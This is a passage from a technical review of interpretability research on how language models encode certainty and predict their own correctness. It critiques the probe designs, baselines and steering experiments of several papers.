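sensitivity at layer ℓ = (1/N) Σ ‖h(ℓ, certain) − h(ℓ, uncertain)‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The distance grew with depth in all three models. In the Llama model, it rose from 2.67 at the first layer to 31.96 at the last. Sridhar and colleagues concluded that later layers progressively encode uncertainty.

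The design cannot support that conclusion, because both versions of a prompt contain both verbs. The versions differ only in the final letter, which is also where the researchers read the activations. The same measurement would give a positive distance if the options were "red" and "blue".

A is the certain option in every example the paper prints, and the paper does not mention shuffling the order. Shuffling would cancel out the letters' contribution to a difference in means, but not to this measure, which averages distances regardless of direction. The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, so swapping the labels "certain" and "uncertain" would leave every value unchanged.

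The distance could also rise with depth simply because residual-stream vectors usually get longer from layer to layer. If two vectors both double in length and the angle between them stays the same, the distance between them doubles. A twelvefold growth in vector length would therefore produce the twelvefold increase found in Llama without any change in how the model distinguishes the two prompts. Dividing the distance by the average vector length would remove this effect.

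Sridhar and colleagues also plotted the activations along their two main axes of variation. The certain and uncertain prompts formed separate clusters, but so would prompts that ended in different letters. In some later layers the clusters swapped sides, which they interpret as a reorganisation of meaning. But principal component analysis, the method that finds these axes, chooses arbitrarily which end of each axis is positive. When researchers compute the axes separately for each layer, the clusters can swap sides for that reason alone.

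The choice of verbs also causes a problem, because "must" can express either a confident inference, as in "He must be at home", or an obligation, as in "He must pay". In a claim that governments must do more to protect privacy, it expresses an obligation, so replacing it with "might" turns a demand into a prediction. Even a flawless measurement would then mix the change in certainty with the change from what ought to happen to what may happen.

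A better test would put the verb inside the sentence and read the activations at a later token that both versions share, such as the full stop. It would also need control pairs that change the verb but hardly affect certainty, such as "must" and "has to". Only a difference larger than the difference within the control pairs would be evidence that the model encodes certainty.

### Plausible and implausible events

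Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied how models represent the plausibility of an event by reading the activations at the final full stop. They used four categories. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable and with fire impossible. Chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable, because the phrase makes no sense.

For each pair of categories, the researchers used matched sentences to compute a difference-in-means direction. To classify a new pair of sentences, they projected both onto this direction and checked which scored higher. This is easier than classifying single sentences because it only requires ranking two similar sentences, without a threshold that works for all topics.

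The controls were stronger than in most work on certainty. The sentences in all four categories were about equally rare in ordinary text, which makes it less likely that the direction just tracks frequency. The researchers compared the direction with the probability that the model assigns to the whole sentence, with random directions, and with the main axes of variation in ordinary text. They then tested it on three other datasets, including one with events that are biologically rather than physically impossible, such as a person being born with wings, and one with pairs like "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which can't be told apart by counting words.

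In the five models with at least two billion parameters, the directions classified the new sentences at least as well as sentence probability did for every pair of categories tested, including the pairs designed to mislead a classifier. The directions did worse in the six smaller models, where sentence probability was better at separating probable events from inconceivable ones. The researchers also report preliminary evidence that steering a model along the directions changes what it writes.

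Lepori and colleagues evaluated the directions at each layer by accuracy, which does not depend on vector length. Coarse distinctions appeared first, with early layers already separating inconceivable events from the rest, and the distinction between improbable and impossible events emerged last. The same order held during training and with increasing model size.

The certainty a sentence expresses is separate from the plausibility of the event it describes. "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" states an impossible event without hedging, while "The drink may have been chilled with ice" hedges about a common one. Human ratings can mix the two. Jiang and de Marneffe note that readers often treat a likely event as fact even when the sentence doesn't commit its author to it. A probe trained on such ratings could therefore succeed partly by detecting how likely the event is.

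### Uncertainty in earnings calls

In *Localization and Steering of Economic Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Wang, Pérez and colleagues looked for a direction that separates predictable from unpredictable business conditions in company executives' statements to investors during earnings calls. They defined uncertainty as the spread of possible outcomes, so "We expect a 10% drop in sales due to tariffs" counts as low uncertainty, while a forecast that sales could fall by anything from 5% to 30% counts as high.

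This label partly overlaps with certainty in the text. For example, an executive can say with complete conviction that nobody knows what will happen next year. In the experiment, however, hedges such as "could" and "may" were among the ways of expressing high uncertainty, so the label and the certainty of the text often changed together.

The researchers built two datasets of 200 pairs each and used half of each for training. For the first, a program combined 20 economic topics with five templates for high uncertainty and five for low. For the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more natural statements. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a prompt with a definition of uncertainty, examples and an instruction to label a statement HIGH or LOW.

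They patched activations from each high-uncertainty statement into the run on its low-uncertainty partner and measured how much the probability of HIGH rose relative to LOW. Within the statement, the effect was largest at the full stop in layer 12. The difference in mean activations between high- and low-uncertainty statements at that point gave a direction that perfectly separated the test statements from the same dataset. The direction computed from the natural statements also classified all the templated ones correctly.

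In the reverse test, from templated to natural statements, accuracy was 67%. The classifier labelled all the high-uncertainty statements correctly but only 34% of the low-uncertainty ones. It treated any projection above zero as high-uncertainty, and the natural statements evidently needed a different boundary. A second classifier, which compared each activation with the average of each class and allowed for how the activations vary, reached 95.5% on the same test. The failure therefore came mostly from the decision rule, although the directions found in the two sets of statements also differed, with a cosine similarity of 0.50 (an angle of 60 degrees).

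The perfect score on the templated data is weak evidence that the direction captures more than vocabulary, because the same ten templates appear in the training and test pairs. A classifier could learn that "chaotic interplay" indicates high uncertainty and "hard-coded" indicates low. Two of the nine sentence frames place phrases from the high-uncertainty templates in both kinds of statement, but the low-uncertainty templates remain recognisable by their own words. Wang and colleagues report that a word-based classifier reached only 69% on the templated statements and 56% on the natural ones. However, that classifier used only a fixed list of 40 terms related to risk and uncertainty, so its scores do not show how well a classifier using all the words would do. The transfer between datasets is better evidence that the direction captures more than vocabulary.

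Steering with the templated direction also made the model label every natural statement HIGH at a strength of 7 and LOW at −7. But the model had already read the instruction to answer with one of these two words when it reached the statement's full stop, so the direction may partly encode the answer the model is about to give.

An investment task avoids this problem because its prompt does not ask for a judgement of uncertainty. The model read financial data and a statement from a real earnings call, then divided $1,000 between the company's stock and US government bonds. High-uncertainty statements lowered the proportion invested in stock by 14 percentage points compared with low-uncertainty ones. Adding the direction from the natural statements generally lowered that proportion, and subtracting the direction raised it.

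The effect varied unevenly with strength. At a strength of 1 the model invested more in shares, and beyond 4 in either direction it often allocated more than the $1,000 it had. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with random directions of the same length, which would show how much of the change comes simply from disturbing the model. The direction may also represent bad news, which often accompanies economic uncertainty.

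### Where certainty classifiers lose resolution

Most of these experiments contrast clearly certain text with clearly uncertain text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether classifiers can also detect smaller changes in certainty. They had two language models make 400 scientific findings sound less or more certain with as few edits as possible. Existing classifiers based on SciBERT then scored the original and edited versions. Each score was the probability of "certain" minus the probability of "uncertain", so the change in score could range from −2 to 2.

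| Classifier | Median change when editing lowered certainty | Median change when editing raised certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty about probability, from Pei and Jurgens | −1.93 | about 0 |
| Certainty in the author's framing, from Pei and Jurgens | −0.75 | about 0 |
| Overall certainty, trained on another set of ratings | −1.03 | 0.04 |

The classifiers detected edits that added doubt but missed those that added conviction. In one example, changing "suggested" to "strongly support" raised the probability of "certain" only from 0.997 to 0.999. Belem and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples of such differences. The classifiers may have learned to recognise doubt and to treat everything else as equally certain.

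Part of the loss may come from the probability scale. In another example, changing "demonstrate" to "definitively prove" raised the probability only from 0.98862 to 0.99762, but the odds rose nearly fivefold, from about 87 to 1 to about 419 to 1. The same increase in odds would move a probability of 0.5 to about 0.83. A probe's score before conversion to a probability (w · h + b for a linear probe) could therefore still distinguish statements that all receive a probability near 1.

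Comparing two texts directly worked better than scoring them one at a time. Belem and colleagues showed both versions to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it to reason about which one expressed more certainty. It identified the intended direction in 99 of 100 sampled pairs where certainty had been lowered and 91 of 100 where it had been raised. It was less reliable on 100 pairs meant to be equally certain. It called 62 of them a tie, and in another 25 its answer depended on the order of the texts.

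People also find small differences hard to judge. In a separate study, 129 annotators judged 240 pairs of original and rewritten sentences, and their agreement was only about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pei and Jurgens's annotators, who had extensive training and judged single findings, had reached 0.67. A probe trained on ratings of subtle differences will have noisy labels even if the model represents those differences clearly.

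### The text's certainty and the model's own

A model has to distinguish "may" from "is" to continue a text well, whether or not it has any information about the truth of the claim. A probe that separates the two therefore shows that the model is sensitive to epistemic language, the words people use to express how sure they are. These words may express the certainty of the text's author, a person quoted in it or the user.

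*Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* studies the last of these cases, using prompts in which users state beliefs with phrases such as "I think the answer is 3". Earlier work had suggested that even capable models fail to acknowledge a user's belief when it is false. The paper tested nine models with 18 epistemic expressions and found that this weakness depends on the phrasing and sometimes disappears. A probe tested with only one such expression could likewise give an unrepresentative result.

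Language about certainty can also change a model's answers. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto inserted 50 phrases between trivia questions and the model's answers. GPT-3 answered 47% of the questions correctly after expressions of doubt and 40% after expressions of certainty. The effect was smaller in GPT-4, which answered 82% correctly after hedges and 79% after emphatic phrases on one set of questions. After expressions of doubt, GPT-3 also spread its probability more evenly over the alternatives to its top answer. A probe that detected only the inserted phrase could therefore predict some of the variation in output certainty, although the phrase contains no information about whether the model knows the answer.

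Conversely, a model can read a hedge and fail to preserve it. Belem and colleagues had five models paraphrase scientific and medical sentences, simplify them, or rewrite them as news. Depending on the model, 30% to 49% of the outputs differed in certainty from the original. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The researchers also asked the models how far they supported or opposed each scientific claim. The answers had almost no relation to the changes in certainty (rank correlation of about −0.1).

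None of the probing experiments on modal verbs, plausible events or earnings calls varied both the certainty expressed in the text and the model's certainty in its own answer. An experiment would have to vary the two independently to find out which one a probe detects. It could present pages that call a city "undoubtedly" or "possibly" the 29th largest in England, using both questions that the model answers consistently and questions on which its answers vary. The readings of a probe for certainty in the text should change with the adverb for both kinds of question, and those of a probe for output certainty should change with the consistency of the answers.

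## Probing whether the model's answer will be right

The probes in the previous section classify text that the model reads. Another large group predicts whether the model's own answer to a question is correct. Researchers often call the output of these probes the model's confidence, although a probe can predict correctness from anything that tends to accompany right answers, including the kind of question.

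### How researchers build a correctness probe

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained probes on two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Their procedure is typical:

1. Sample answers. The models answered 10,000 training questions from TriviaQA.
2. Grade them. A second model, Qwen3-32B, compared each answer with the key, and the researchers checked 700 cases by hand.
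3. Store one activation vector per answer. They took it from the last token before the answer, when the model had finished its written reasoning.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the grade from the vector. They chose the layer on separate validation questions.
5. Test the probe on new questions. They used 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, three of which had played no part in training, and sampled ten answers to each question.

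They then compared the probe's probabilities with the confidence that the models stated. Their main measure was expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups answers by score and averages the gap between each group's mean score and its share of correct answers. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Test set | Accuracy | Error of stated confidence | Error of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
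| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| Natural Questions | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

A probe that had learned only the average accuracy on TriviaQA would give every answer a score of about 0.73, and its error on SimpleQA would be about 0.66. The actual probe gave much lower scores on SimpleQA, so it responded to something about those questions or the model's reaction to them.

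Other researchers store the activation before the model starts its answer or after it finishes. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared the two in five open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models estimated their chance of success before and after answering, and Kale trained probes on the last token of each request. On factual questions, the best probes before the answer had a calibration error 0.18 lower than stated confidence and an AUROC 0.11 higher. After the answer, the differences were 0.17 and 0.10. The gains were smaller in mathematics, where AUROC was 0.05 higher before the answer and 0.07 higher after it.

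Across most layers, the probes were better calibrated after the answer than before. Kale therefore used the later probe to train an earlier one, a method called future confidence distillation. If tᵢ is the later probe's score for example i, the earlier predictor D learns from the activation before the answer to minimise:

Σ (D(hᵢ, before) − tᵢ)²

The resulting predictor recovered much of the improvement in calibration without needing an answer, so it cannot have worked by detecting errors in one. It may have succeeded because tᵢ is a graded estimate, while the usual label records only whether one answer was right or wrong.

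When a model reasons in writing, it is hard to tell whether an activation comes from before the answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. In an early test, the probe used all the text before the line "FINAL ANSWER". An audit of the logic questions showed that the model had already stated the correct conclusion by that point in 56% of its answers, so the probe could have been checking a stated conclusion instead of predicting whether the answer would be right.

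Kirin also found faults in the mathematics test. The text stopped where the correct number first appeared, so its length depended on the label. Many labels also reflected a limit on answer length. With a limit of 224 tokens, 61% of the answers counted as correct, but with 448 tokens, 94% of the answers the grading program could read were correct.

### Truth and misconception in *The Confidence Manifold*

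In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how many dimensions of the residual stream a correctness probe needs. They tested 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, each supplied with right and wrong answers. The models read a question followed by one of these answers, rather than writing their own, and the researchers stored the activation at the last token.

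The label in Cho and colleagues' experiment records whether a supplied answer states the truth or a misconception. Despite the paper's title, this is not confidence in any of the five senses that this report distinguishes, and the experiment is closer to Marks and Tegmark's work on true and false statements. Cho and colleagues say that by "confidence" they mean an internal representation of correctness, as opposed to uncertainty in the output.

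Linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97, depending on the model. The researchers then used partial least squares, which finds the directions most strongly related to a label, and trained probes on the first few. Performance peaked at 2 to 8 dimensions and then declined. For GPT-2, the smallest model, AUROC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32.

Most of the signal was in the first dimension, which alone gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.93. The others added only 0.02 to 0.07. Where the peak falls also depends on the amount of data, because weak directions are hard to estimate reliably from a small training set. The range of 2 to 8 is therefore how many dimensions a probe can use with this dataset, and the model may use more.

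Within this small subspace, a very simple rule worked about as well as a trained probe. Let d₁ be an activation's distance from the average correct example and d₀ its distance from the average incorrect one. Then:

score = σ(d₀ − d₁)

The rule relies on averages, so it needs few labelled examples. With 25 labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.69 on GPT-2, which Cho and colleagues describe as 90% of its value with all the data. Since guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, the rule achieved about 70% of its full improvement over guessing with 25 labels.

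To test whether the direction affects behaviour, the researchers used it to steer Qwen2-7B while the model answered 617 held-out questions from TruthfulQA. Adding the direction lowered the error rate from 56% to 52%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 61%. Random directions changed the rate by less than one point. Five other models showed similar effects, so the direction influences answers somewhat, though adding it didn't correct most errors.

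They also erased the direction in five models, after which probes could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.48 to 0.51). This confirms that the erasure removed the information linear probes rely on, as it is designed to do, but not that the models need that information to answer correctly. They then swapped part of the activation between correct and incorrect examples, and in the five models tested, the effect was strongest with one to five dimensions.

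Because every question appears with both right and wrong answers, the probe cannot succeed just by recognising hard questions. It could still rely on how the answers are written. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.54, and the probe also worked on paraphrases. However, the right answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial, and a paraphrase keeps the denial. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained only on the answers' text would show how much of the probe's performance wording could explain.

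### How much activations add to the output

A probe needs access to a model's activations, so its practical value depends on how much it improves on the model's output. A common baseline is P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true. Cho and colleagues found that probes had a large advantage over P(True) only on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Across four models, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.64 on that dataset, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for probes. On three ordinary datasets of questions and claims, Qwen2-7B's P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 and the distance rule 0.91 to 0.97.

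Some of the baselines were poorly suited to TruthfulQA. Semantic entropy is usually defined per question, so it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score. It reached only 0.55 to 0.60 in this comparison.

P(True) is also easy to measure badly. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) found that a widely available implementation measures the probability of "True" where the model is about to write something else, often an answer letter. For Qwen3-4B, this gave an AUROC of 0.42 on the multiple-choice test MMLU and 0.19 on TriviaQA, both worse than guessing. Measuring the probability where the model chooses between the two labels gave a better ranking. Comparing a probe with the faulty baseline can make the probe look better than it is.

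The choice of baseline matters just as much when a probe selects answers. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average activation for each question's wrong answers from the activation for its right answer, then averaged the differences over 50 questions to get a direction. They then chose the option that scored highest along it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, this raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 44% to 67%. The 44% baseline came from choosing the option to whose text the model assigned the highest probability, which penalises unusual phrasing. Asking the model to pick a letter might have been a stronger baseline.

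Studies that combine a probe with a good baseline built from the model's output usually find smaller gains. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) built a predictor from several features of the output, then added activations. On multiple-choice questions, AUROC rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a second task, where the label depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, it rose by 0.002 and 0.004. The output features alone already scored close to the maximum on that task.

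In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60% of the probes' signal across 14 models. The remaining signal could not be recovered from the output, and its size depended on the model's architecture and training.

Much of the disagreement between these results comes from how often the model is confident but wrong on each dataset, because probes add more when such errors are common. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared probes with output confidence on the half of each dataset where the model was most confident. On TruthfulQA, 39% of those confident answers were wrong, and the probes' median advantage in AUROC was 0.18 or 0.30, depending on how the researchers fitted them. On four other datasets, 12% to 26% of the confident answers were wrong, and the probes'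 advantage was uneven.

### Recognising hard questions

A probe trained to predict whether a model's answers will be marked correct can do so for many answers without any information about the model's certainty. If a model is good at science and poor at history, a probe that recognises history questions will predict many of its errors. The probe can also use the question's format, because questions with two possible answers are easier to get right by luck than open ones. An incomplete answer key makes certain kinds of question look harder than they are, and the probe can learn to recognise those too.

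Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well a classifier could use such clues to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer a question correctly. The classifier had no access to Llama and received only an encoding of the question from a model with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many of the answers. The classifier's AUROC was still between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

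The highest of these scores was for ParaRel, a collection of factual questions. A probe on Llama's activations reached 0.89 there, only 0.06 more than the outside classifier. The researchers then divided the data so that training and test questions came from different subject areas:

| ParaRel | Outside classifier | Probe on Llama's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject areas in training and test | 0.83 | 0.89 |
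| Different subject areas | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Both scores fell sharply, so much of the original performance had come from recognising subjects. The gap between them grew to 0.13, which suggests that the activations contained information beyond the subject's identity. But the output probabilities also contained this information. When Llama had to answer in one word, the probabilities at the start of its answer gave an AUROC of 0.73 on the divided data, slightly higher than the probe's.

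*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found an even smaller gain from probing in a similar check on small models. Its baseline predicted accuracy from each question's topic and broad category of difficulty. Compared with this baseline, activations made the predictions 2.4 percentage points more accurate across all questions but 2.5 points less accurate on the most obscure ones. Both changes were within the experiment's noise.

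### Comparing answers to the same question

If a test pools answers to different questions, a probe can score well by detecting which questions are hard. Pooling gave the same advantage to the token probabilities that Zhou and colleagues studied in reasoning models. Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question removes this advantage.

Xi and colleagues' probes did worse in this comparison. Their AUROC was 0.65 for Qwen3-14B and 0.64 for Ministral, and on every dataset it was 0.07 to 0.24 lower than the pooled figure. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as choosing the most common answer. The probes were therefore useful for estimating how likely the model was to be right about a question, but poor at finding the right answer among several.

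Kirin tested the same distinction while controlling for three simpler explanations. Each question was a logic puzzle that gave some facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Ouro-RLTT answered each puzzle four times. Kirin controlled for length by using only the first 48 tokens of each answer for the probe. Kirin also excluded answers in which a detector found a stated conclusion within those tokens.

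The second control was token confidence, the probability the model gave to the tokens it had written. In the first experiment it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.76 for the probe. Token confidence is a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is, so this gap is weaker evidence than it seems that the activations contain extra information.

Kirin therefore repeated the test on 1,164 new puzzles and added six facts about each one to the baseline, including the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline reached an AUROC of 0.681, and the probe 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, which was 0.053 higher than the baseline alone, but the 95% confidence interval for that increase ran from −0.006 to 0.109. With difficulty included in the baseline, the result no longer clearly showed that the activations added anything.

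The comparison within questions gave a clearer result on these puzzles. In 74% of the held-out pairs, the probe gave the correct answer a higher score than the incorrect one, compared with 52% for the baseline. Kirin ran similar tests on a related version of the model and on the mathematics problems in GSM8K:

| Test | Pairs of answers | Correct answer scored higher | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
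| Logic, held-out puzzles | 73 | 74% | 64% to 83% |
| Logic, all puzzles | 237 | 71% | 65% to 77% |
| Logic, related model | 102 | 57% | 46% to 67% |
| GSM8K | 253 | 53% | 45% to 61% |

For the last two tests, the interval includes 50%, so they neither confirm the effect nor rule it out.

A simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens picked the correct answer in 75% of the held-out pairs, so even the positive result does not require access to the activations. Timing seems to explain part of this result. In 78% of all the pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner, and the probe scored 76% on those pairs but only 52% on the others. The opening words may already show that the model will conclude quickly, and on these puzzles quick conclusions were more often wrong.

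Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, also found that the text of a solution contains most of the signal about whether it is correct. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. A correctness probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the written solution, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The researchers had decided in advance that only an advantage of at least 0.05 would count as evidence that a probe used information in the activations, and the probe's advantage was smaller than that for both models.

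### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

A probe that measured a general sense of being right should work on any task. Xi and colleagues' probe, trained on TriviaQA, also worked on other short factual questions. On the mathematics dataset MATH-500, it still tended to rank right answers above wrong ones, but its scores no longer matched how often the model was right.

Cho and colleagues found much weaker transfer. Their probes, trained on TruthfulQA, averaged an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. On HaluEval, a collection of correct and invented answers, AUROC was 0.18 to 0.47, so the probes tended to rank the invented answers higher than the correct ones. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. Its direction was almost at right angles to the TruthfulQA probe's, with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.08.

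Training a probe on several datasets at once raised its average AUROC on a dataset left out of training to between 0.73 and 0.91 in five instruction-tuned models. It hardly helped in the three GPT-2 models, which were smaller and not instruction-tuned, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered. The improvement suggests that the datasets share some usable signal, which a probe trained on only one of them can miss by relying on clues specific to that dataset.

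Armstrong and colleagues report the same pattern for answer selection. Their direction from ARC-Challenge also improved accuracy on related MMLU subjects, but not on TruthfulQA. In two of the three models they compared, the directions for the three datasets had cosine similarities below 0.15. They conclude that models represent several kinds of correctness separately, but different clues in the three datasets could also produce such low similarities.

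*The Knowing-Saying Gap* tested chains of arithmetic steps in which the researchers had corrupted part of the context. Linear probes detected the corruption almost perfectly, but their scores did not predict whether the model's final answer would be correct.

### Answers that are consistently wrong

A warning signal would be most valuable when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because repeating the question does not expose the mistake. To find such cases, Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, presenting each one with its options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer each time, the probe's score still averaged 0.67. The other measures of confidence were also high, at 0.65 to 0.89.

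Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They distinguish errors that draw on what the model has learned about a subject from errors that don't. Activations for the first kind largely overlapped with those for correct answers, while activations for the second kind formed separate clusters that were easy to detect. On this account, a probe detects whether the model has recalled something about the subject. If the model has learned to associate Bournemouth with the wrong rank among English cities, its activations when recalling that association will look much like those when recalling a fact.

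The two probes had different training, so this result and Cho and colleagues' success on misconceptions do not necessarily conflict. Cho and colleagues trained their probe on labelled truths and misconceptions and tested it on more of the same kind. Xi and colleagues trained theirs on the model's own right and wrong answers, many of which differed in whether the model knew the subject at all. Cho and colleagues' result shows that activations can separate misconceptions from truths when a probe has examples of both. It does not provide a general way to detect confident mistakes, especially since the TruthfulQA probes transferred poorly.

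*Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe at the first turn of a conversation and used it unchanged as Qwen2.5-7B continued to discuss the same question. The probe's score moved with the answer the model kept. Because a model can keep a wrong answer as firmly as a right one, such a score would not reliably reveal a consistent mistake.

### Could another model make the same prediction?

If a correctness probe measures a model's own certainty, it should work better on that model's activations than on another's. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. One probe used the model's own activations at the end of the question, and the others used the activations of the other two models reading the same question.

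On the full test sets, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so one model's chance of success was a good guide to another's. To find information specific to one model, the researchers looked only at questions that just one of the two models answered correctly.

On these questions, a model's own activations gave a small advantage for facts, raising AUROC at the best layer by 0.03 to 0.08 over the best alternative. The advantage was absent in early layers and grew with depth, as expected if it reflected what each model could recall. In mathematics, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage, and on one dataset the other models' activations gave clearly better predictions.

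Even for facts, the signal specific to the model was weak. The paper also gives each advantage as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score. Working back from these percentages gives an AUROC of only about 0.53 to 0.59 for probes on a model's own activations on the disputed questions. Most of their success on the full test sets therefore came from questions on which the models agreed.

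*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion without probes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which MMLU questions each would answer correctly. Qwen, the more capable model, predicted Llama's results better than Llama did, so the predictor's capability mattered more than whether it was predicting its own answers.

These comparisons do not rule out an internal sense of certainty, because a model could represent a question's difficulty and use it to judge its own answer. But a probe's accuracy is not evidence of this when an observer can predict the same outcomes from the question. For now, correctness probes are best understood mainly as estimates of how hard a question is for similar models. On factual questions, the probes also pick up a small signal about what the particular model can recall.

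## Probing and steering what a model says about its certainty

A correctness probe predicts a grade that comes from outside the model. Hedges and confidence ratings are part of the model's own output, so researchers can test more directly whether an internal direction affects them, by changing the activations along that direction and checking whether the model's statement changes. Researchers have run such experiments on both certainty in wording and reported confidence.

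### A direction for hedged wording

Ji and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, with an instruction to hedge any answer they were unsure of. A larger Llama model scored how uncertain the wording of each answer was. For each layer ℓ, the researchers took the mean activation at the last token of the questions with the most hedged answers and subtracted the mean for those with the least hedged answers. They rescaled this difference in means to a length of 1 to get a direction, r(ℓ). Because these activations precede the answer, r cannot come from hedging words that the model has already written. It captures whatever distinguishes questions that will get hedged answers from those that will get unhedged ones, which may include how well the model knows the subject.

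From the middle layers on, the two groups of questions formed separate clusters, and the directions from the three datasets were similar. To steer a model, Ji and colleagues added αr(ℓ) at every token in roughly the second half of the layers. In all three models and on all three datasets, positive values of α made the answers sound less certain and negative values more certain. The direction from TriviaQA also changed the wording of answers to the other two datasets' questions. Qwen reacted less than the other models to the same α, which the researchers attribute to its longer activation vectors. Adding a vector of fixed length changes a longer activation proportionally less.

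The larger Llama model both selected the questions that defined the direction and scored the steered answers. If it responded to some other property that often accompanies hedging, such as answer length, the direction could control that property and the test would still seem to succeed. The researchers therefore built a second direction without that model, choosing the two groups of questions by how similar the answers were to a list of typical expressions of doubt. Steering with this direction also changed the larger model's scores as expected, although they tried it only with Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA. Selecting the questions with two other judge models also gave similar directions.

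This check makes it unlikely that the direction reflects one judge's quirks, but it does not separate hedging from refusal, because the list of expressions includes both "I'm not entirely sure, but..." and "I simply don't know".

### How much of the effect is refusal

Without the instruction to hedge, the models rarely did so. They either gave a flat answer or declined to answer. Ji and colleagues used the direction to add doubt where repeated answers disagreed. When a detector flagged an answer as a likely error, they steered with a strength of:

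α = (semantic entropy / ln N) − uncertainty in wording

Here N is the number of sampled answers, so the first term runs from 0 to 1. They set negative values to 0 and capped α at a maximum for each model. They counted wrong answers as confident hallucinations if the uncertainty in their wording fell below a threshold. The rate of confident hallucinations fell by a relative 29.6%, averaged over the three models and Llama 3.1 70B.

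A confident error can disappear because the model hedges it or because the model no longer gives an answer. The rates below, averaged over the three datasets, allow a rough division:

| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Hedged errors after | Increase in refusals | Correct answers before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% | 22.3% | 3.4% | 8.8 points | 48.5%, 46.4% |
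| Mistral 7B | 46.9% | 29.1% | 6.3% | 13.4 points | 45.3%, 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% | 34.6% | 8.5% | 5.9 points | 35.7%, 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% | 23.5% | 3.5% | 4.0 points | 64.1%, 62.9% |

In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, about two thirds of the reduction came from wrong answers that turned into refusals. In the other two models, the share was about 40%.

How the researchers built the direction helps explain this. The judge's instructions set the uncertainty of a refusal at 1. In their worked examples, an answer that starts with "I think" scores only 0.2, and one that starts with "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" scores 0.4. For the experiment on hallucinations, the uncertain group contained only questions whose answers averaged at least 0.9. If the judge followed its examples, nearly all of those answers were refusals, so the direction mainly contrasts refusing with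 answering.

Weak steering can produce a hedge where stronger steering produces a refusal. Without steering, a model correctly answered that the Harlem River bounds Manhattan along with the Hudson and the East River. At a steering strength (α) of 0.14, its answer expressed uncertainty but named the same river. At 1.4, the answer was that it could not verify the name. Assertion, hedging and refusal may lie on a single scale, or weak steering towards refusal may simply produce a hedge. Testing a direction built only from answers that hedge but still name something would help distinguish these explanations.

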